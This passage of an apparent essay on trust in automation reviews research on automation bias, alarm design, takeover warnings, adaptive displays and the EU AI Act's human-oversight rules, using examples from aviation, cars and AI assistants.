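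Their distrust may have been reasonable, because a broken fuel light suggests that the rental company neglects its cars. Suppose one rental car in five is badly maintained, and each device in those cars has a 30% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% in the others. The chance that the cruise control is faulty is about 8% before the trip, and rises to about 24% once the driver knows that the fuel light is faulty. The driver is right to be warier, at least until the cruise control has built up a good record of its own.

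Rice and colleagues also examined whose distrust spreads most. Age, gender, income and education did not predict it. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. The researchers suggest that the spread may be partly emotional. However, participants reported these feelings after reading about a failure and rating the devices, so their answers may reflect the distrust they had just expressed.

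In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans’ Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020), eighty participants experienced such errors directly while doing a visual search task in a simulated self-driving car that warned them about stopped vehicles ahead. Over 12 events, the car gave four false alarms, missed four obstacles, made two errors of each type, or made none. Trust in the driving system was lower after misses than after false alarms, the reverse of what Tunstall and colleagues found with gauges. The scoring may explain the difference, because participants lost points whenever they failed to take over in time and the emergency brakes came on, so a missed obstacle could lose them more points than a needless warning.

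But participants rated the driving system as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether the bad warnings made them distrust the steering. Even if they did, that distrust could be justified. Warnings and steering often use the same sensors, and a car that fails to warn about an obstacle may not have detected it. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, a faulty sensor triggered a false stall warning and caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. A pilot would have been right to treat the false warning as a reason to distrust other automation.

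Stocker, Richter and Ebinger (2025), in *Feature-Specific Trust Calibration in Physical AI Systems*, repeatedly measured trust in individual features of partially automated cars. Trust changed as people gained experience and differed significantly between features, so these drivers didn't have a single level of trust for the whole car. But trust in two features can differ and still fall together when one of them fails. To test for that, researchers would need to make only the warning fail, then measure how much drivers trust the automated steering and how often they use it.

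### An AI assistant that summarises and acts

An AI assistant that summarises a user's emails may also be able to answer them. The summaries are a perceptual aid because they help the user recognise what matters in a long message. If the assistant sends replies without asking, it is also a control aid. Months of good summaries might lead the user to let it reply unsupervised, with little evidence of how well it replies.

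The closest evidence for this prediction is Ross's experiment, in which a good partner raised trust in a poor agent even though participants could judge the poor agent on 60 trials of its own. A user who has never seen the assistant answer an email can judge it only by its summaries. The assistant also has the same name for both jobs, so the user has less reason to judge them separately. The summaries may seem better than they are, because someone who reads only the summary won't notice what it left out.

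If an email assistant summarizes messages well, that is only weak evidence that it will reply to them well. It may accurately report that a customer is angry about a late delivery and then promise a refund the company doesn't offer. The user can correct a bad summary by opening the original email, but the customer may read a bad reply before the user can correct it.

Two findings also give reason to doubt the prediction. Ross's participants trusted the poor agent more when it had a good partner, but they did not agree with it more often. Users of Claude Code rejected its plans far more often than its requests to act, so people may respond very differently to different outputs from the same assistant.

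An experiment could test the prediction by giving two groups assistants that write identical replies but summarize well for one group and poorly for the other. If trust spreads from summaries to actions, the group with good summaries should be quicker to let the assistant send replies without approval.

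## Designing human oversight for each kind of aid

A person who oversees an aid stops a failure only by looking at the right thing, recognising that something is wrong and acting in time. Suppose an overseer looks in time at half of all failures, recognises 80% of those, and acts soon enough on 60% of the ones they recognise. Oversight then catches

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

or 24% of failures. If the overseer looked in time at 90% of failures, the total would rise to 43%. Raising recognition to 90% instead would bring it only to 27%, because recognition was already the strongest step.

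Improving one step can also make another worse. If a richer display gets users to look 90% of the time but takes so long to read that their chance of acting in time falls from 60% to 30%, they catch 22% of failures, slightly fewer than before.

Each kind of aid tends to weaken a different step of oversight. Perceptual aids mostly weaken looking, because people search less where the aid has marked nothing. The students in Skitka's study, for example, missed many of the events their aid failed to announce. Cognitive aids mostly weaken recognition, because users see the advice but often lack the evidence to judge it. Control aids also weaken looking, but they weaken timely action most, because the person has to work out what the machine is doing and take over before harm occurs.

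### Alarms worth answering

To set an alarm's threshold, a designer weighs the harm of a missed danger against the cost of a needless response. The usual rule is to sound the alarm when the probability of danger is above

F ÷ (F + M)

where F is the cost of responding when nothing is wrong, and M is the extra cost of not responding when something is. The simulated building search by Akash and colleagues makes a convenient example because its penalties are in seconds. Heavy armour wasted 4 seconds if a building was safe, while light armour cost 16 seconds more than heavy armour if gunmen were inside. Since 4 ÷ (4 + 16) is 0.2, people should have worn heavy armour whenever the chance of gunmen was above 20%.

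The robot's advice broke this rule. Half the buildings contained gunmen and the robot was right 70% of the time, so when it reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance of meeting some. Participants who then followed its advice to wear light armour would average 9 seconds per building, compared with 7 in heavy armour. Without other evidence, they should have worn heavy armour every time. They couldn't work this out because nobody had told them how often the robot was wrong.

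There is a good argument for disclosing error rates, but disclosure helps only if it changes what people should do and they act on it. The sonar operators in Knocton and colleagues' experiment trusted their aid more when they knew its false-alarm rate, but the information didn't help them find mines. The FAA's 2003 design standard recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable, especially when the danger is rare. This takes almost no effort, although a single error rate doesn't show how the aid's accuracy differs between easy and hard cases.

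The threshold rule also assumes that people answer every alarm. In the earlier airport example, the more sensitive setting caught 12 more weapons than the stricter one but led to 396 more needless searches. Most airports would probably accept 33 needless searches for each extra weapon found. But if the extra false alarms led officers to ignore more than about one alarm in eight, they would find fewer weapons than with the stricter setting. The FAA warns designers that people ignore or switch off alarms that are usually false.

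A graded alarm may reduce the problem by distinguishing a possible danger from a likely one. Akash and colleagues tested something similar with three versions of a robot. The first gave only a report and a recommendation, the second added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the third added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building. The analysis covered 196 people recruited online, who each searched 15 buildings with each version.

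Participants made the best decisions with the images, followed by the bar and then the report alone, but they were also slowest when they had the images' raw evidence. The experiment can't show how much the images would have helped without the bar. The benefit depends on whether users can interpret the evidence, and a thermal image of a gunman is probably easier to read than a sonar image of a mine.

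People can also notice an alarm without understanding it. Mosier and colleagues describe American Airlines Flight 1400, on which a valve stuck open during the climb from St. Louis in 2007 and turned on a warning light. The pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not consult the relevant checklist. When the fire alarm sounded moments later, it seemed to surprise the first officer, who had not expected a stuck valve to cause a fire. A warning that named the possible consequence might have helped, but it would have taken longer to read, and many such messages could slow pilots down.

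### Advice that people can check

Asking for a person's answer before showing them the aid's can protect their judgement. A doctor who has already chosen a diagnosis can see at once whether the software disagrees. The German breast-screening programme works partly like this, because the software's alert appears only after a radiologist has marked an examination as normal. But Eisemann and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with one that showed the alert from the start, so the order may not be why radiologists found more cancers.

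When people answer before seeing an aid's advice, they lose most of the time it could save, because they still do the whole job. Answering first may also make them cling to their first answer. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants gave advice too little weight after making their own estimates. A pilot with only seconds to obey a collision-avoidance order can't answer first at all.

A hospital could limit the extra work by asking staff, in a random tenth of cases, to answer before they see the software's answer. If it handled 1,000 cases a month and the software was wrong in 5% of them, that tenth would contain about five errors a month. Staff could notice a sharp decline in the software's accuracy, but not a small one. They would also keep some practice at deciding alone.

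Showing the aid's uncertainty takes less time, but the displayed uncertainty has to track the aid's real accuracy, which it barely did in the 2025 ship experiment. The FAA recommends more specific warnings that data are missing, unreliable or invalid, or that the system is using backup data. These may be more useful than a percentage such as "confidence 72%", because users can see what to check. For example, a pilot who sees that the weather data are 40 minutes old can ask for newer data.

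Checks also need to be quick. As the pump example showed, a test worth doing with a poor aid can waste time with a better one. Designers who improve an aid must therefore make checks quicker too, or users will have good reason to stop checking.

The FAA suggests combining related information in one display, because people monitor poorly when they have to gather it from many indicators. It also suggests making other evidence as prominent as the aid's output, which it says may suppress automation bias. However, visible evidence is not enough by itself. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

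A designer could also put the most relevant reading beside each recommendation, such as the pump's pressure next to the advice to replace it. But the software would select the reading, and might select one that supports a mistaken recommendation. Requiring people to type in what they read could also help. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, four students opened all the necessary readings but couldn't report them correctly afterwards. Typing in the figures would add a few seconds to each check, but it might have caught these students when a tick box would not have.

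### Control that people can take back

An autopilot has several modes, and a pilot who is wrong about which one is active may give it the wrong command. The FAA recommends having few modes, making the current one clear and labelling rarely used ones plainly, for example "ENG OUT" for the function that handles engine failure. Its standard also requires that failures be obvious, and warns that automation that gives little feedback can surprise users.

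Even a system's emergency mode can cause confusion. The FAA describes an early version of STARS, an air traffic control system, in which the full and emergency services used the mouse differently and showed status with different codes. Controllers would have had to learn both, and then switch to the less familiar one when something had already gone wrong. A human-factors team recommended giving both services the same codes and commands, which takes design work but demands no attention from the user.

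People also need enough warning before they take over. The FAA recommends basing the warning on an estimate of how long users need to adjust. An average is not enough, because drivers vary. Suppose the time they need to take control is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A 6-second warning would be too short for half of them. A 10-second warning would be enough for about 98%, but at 110 kilometres per hour the car would have to predict the need for a takeover about 300 metres ahead. Earlier predictions are also more often wrong, so longer warnings are likely to bring more false alarms. This matters for trust because Kraus and colleagues found that takeover requests temporarily lowered it.

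To keep people attentive and in practice, the FAA recommends no more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a time, and periods of manual control during long stretches of automation. It cites laboratory experiments in which people alternated between manual and automated control every ten minutes without performing worse. These experiments show that short stretches of automation did no harm, but not that manual control repairs the harm done by long ones. People also lose the benefits of the automation while they are in manual control.

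There is especially little evidence on skill. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved the handling of failures by about 0.30. But none of the studies measured skill over the long term, and only two tested how well people did the job by hand afterwards. One found no difference and the other found a slight decline.

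Training with failures has better support, since students tested by Manzey and colleagues were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail early on. They also trusted the aid less, which might lead less patient users to stop using it. People may also learn to catch only the kinds of failure they have practised, so training should include a variety of failures.

For tasks with high risk and uncertainty, the FAA recommends that automation do no more than suggest an action. An AI agent could then propose deleting a customer database, for example, but a person would have to approve it. Approval protects the database only if the person reads the request, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Users rejected plans far more often than single actions, so it may be better to ask them to approve the plan and the few steps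 that can't be undone.

Another option is to make an action reversible for a while. An agent could move the database to an archive and delete it a week later, which gives the overseer seven days to act instead of a few seconds. The main cost is storage. Delay doesn't help when waiting is dangerous, and the FAA's rule that users should be able to override automation has an exception for situations where they don't have enough time to decide. The F-16's automatic pull-up is one such case.

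### What the Army's aviators did with a more transparent display

Much of this advice assumes that people do better when they can see what a machine is doing and why. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once in the same kind of desktop simulation that Ranes and colleagues used. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate became too high or too low, the system proposed or made changes to what was automated.

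Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, the system used a coloured switch to suggest handing over a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the other two, the system moved tasks without the aviator's approval. One session of each type also had a transparent display, which showed the workload estimate and the thresholds behind the system's choices and let aviators adjust its decisions to some extent. In the remaining two sessions, which were opaque, they saw only the switches.

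Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and harmed multitasking. They recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on demand. But the averages in their own report point the other way:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload as aviators rated it (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
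| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| System-monitoring score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Communications score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18 | 12 | 33 | 14 |

(The report gives some of these scores a minus sign so that higher numbers always mean more workload or more trust. The table removes it.)

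Aviators rated their workload about the same with both displays. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and system monitoring, differed clearly between displays, and both were better with the transparent one. The reported increase in workload comes from a test that combined all ten measures, which can show that the displays had different effects but not which was better. Vogl and colleagues probably misread the direction of the reversed scores, unless the columns of the published table are in the wrong order.

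Aviators using the transparent display were much better at anticipating what would happen next but somewhat worse at understanding the current situation, mainly when the system moved tasks without asking. The study is therefore weak grounds for hiding information from pilots, but it doesn't show that more information is always safe, since a crowded cockpit in bad weather demands more than a desktop simulation.

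The results for handovers are clearer. Aviators understood the situation better, and handled communications much better, when they decided on the handover themselves. Part of the gain in understanding may be trivial, because one question was which tasks had been automated, and people who had pressed the switches would naturally remember. The FAA similarly advises that adaptive automation should not start unexpectedly, although the system may need to act first when workload rises suddenly. Johnson also found that the benefits were smallest and least consistent when automation took over because the person's performance had dropped.

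Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handovers improved trust. This conclusion rests mainly on gaze, because the aviators' trust ratings did not clearly differ. Aviators spent about half as much time looking at the automated fuel task when they had chosen the handovers. But the automation scored only about 80% on that task, so looking at it less was not obviously wise. Doing so would reduce the first of the three chances in the calculation at the start of this section.

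In another experiment, reported in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) varied how much an aid for military surveillance explained and how reliable it was. Greater reliability raised trust, but more explanation had no detectable effect on trust or on how often people handed the task over. Lehman suggests that participants may have been too busy to use the explanations. Participants also preferred to keep control, even when this made them run out of time.

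### Changing the display with the user's trust

If extra information helps at some moments and slows people down at others, a system could vary how much it shows. Akash and colleagues built one that estimated each person's trust and workload during the building search. It inferred trust from whether people agreed with the robot and workload from how quickly they responded. It then chose between the report alone, the report with the bar, and the full display with thermal images, using a score that combined good decisions with speed:

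score = ζ × decision score + (1 − ζ) × speed score

When ζ was 0.5, the two counted equally and the system never showed the images, because they took too long to read. When ζ was 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images when estimated trust was very high, to stop people from following the robot blindly.

Akash and colleagues tested these versions on two further groups, of 100 and 97 people. The adaptive displays fell between the simplest and the fullest display on both decision quality and speed. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the bar alone, but more slowly. No display led to more accurate decisions than showing the images every time. Adapting the display therefore let designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed.

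The system's estimate of trust also mostly reflected whether the person agreed with the robot. In the model, a person with high trust agreed with the robot 98% of the time, and a person with low trust almost always disagreed. Someone who studied the thermal images, saw an empty building and agreed with the robot would count as trusting it, even though they had relied on their own reading of the images.

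*Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) proposes nearly the opposite rule, in which users with less trust see more. It represents trust by the number of facts about a system that its user must be able to work out from the display. In one example, an operator must keep a robot moving along a line above a minimum speed. An operator with high trust needs to see only the speed, while one with very low trust needs the robot's position and the direction of its camera, and can work out speed and acceleration from changes in position. The method finds the smallest display that meets the requirement. Vinod and colleagues demonstrated it on a model power grid, not on human operators.

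Vinod and colleagues' rule gives doubtful users the information they need to supervise the machine, while Akash and colleagues' rule interrupts users who may be agreeing too easily. The second seems more important for catching failures, because doubtful users are already likely to look for evidence. The same reasoning counts against Vogl and colleagues' recommendation to show explanations only on demand, since the users who most need them are the least likely to ask.

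### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems that include all three kinds of aid. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is mainly perceptual. Software that sorts job applications is cognitive, and a safety component in robot-assisted surgery may be a control aid.

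As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
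- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These duties cover looking, recognising and acting, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how often overseers must succeed at any of them. The last duty is also hard to meet for some control aids. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state, so its designers have to provide something better than a stop button.

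Awareness of automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Even after training about it, Skitka's students followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, and the training did not help them notice unannounced events. The FAA recommends such training but concedes that it may do less for experts and for errors of omission. An employer who shows that its staff know about automation bias has therefore given little evidence that they will catch an error.

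Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. If each person independently caught 24% of wrong matches, two would catch 42%. The second person would add nothing if both failed on the same faces, which could well happen because some pairs of faces are hard for almost everyone. Checking separately matters, since Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone.

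None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. By October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared, and it covers how companies manage quality.

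Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Judging by the evidence on automation bias, though, the problem with Article 14 is that a company could spend a lot on training and documents without finding out whether its overseers catch errors. Companies could use the extra time to plant known errors and count how many their staff catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

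### Cooperation as well as calibration

All of these measures are meant to fit the person's trust to a fixed aid. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that this is too narrow for increasingly capable machines. The criticism carries some weight because Lee co-wrote the field's standard definition of trust. In their view, designers should aim "to support a process of trusting through automation responsivity" rather than to maximise or even calibrate trust. A responsive aid adjusts to what its users want and do, so people and automation influence each other.

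Calibrated trust can't settle a conflict between goals. Suppose a flight computer recommends the route that uses the least fuel, but the captain wants to avoid turbulence because a passenger is injured. The captain may know exactly how accurate the computer is and still have no use for the route. It would help more to let the captain add the new goal and get another recommendation. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, which suggests that such control would also reduce disuse.

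The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had a similar problem because, according to Mosier and colleagues, the aircraft's monitoring system could not adapt its list of actions to the wider situation. Better calibrated trust might have led the crew to abandon the list sooner, but it would not have improved the list. A responsive system might have removed the actions they had already completed and grouped the rest by what still worked.

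Chiou and Lee's article is a review that proposes a framework, so it doesn't show that responsive aids lead to fewer accidents. Responsiveness also has risks. An aid that gives way to its user will do so even when the user is wrong, which would be disastrous in a ground-proximity alarm. An aid that keeps adapting is also harder to predict, and the FAA requires predictable behaviour so that users can recognise failures.

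Responsiveness is therefore most useful for cognitive aids, whose users often have time to object and ask again. A control aid can offer it within limits, for example by letting a driver ask for a larger gap to the car in front without switching the automation off. A person who has only seconds to react to an alarm mainly needs to know whether to believe it.
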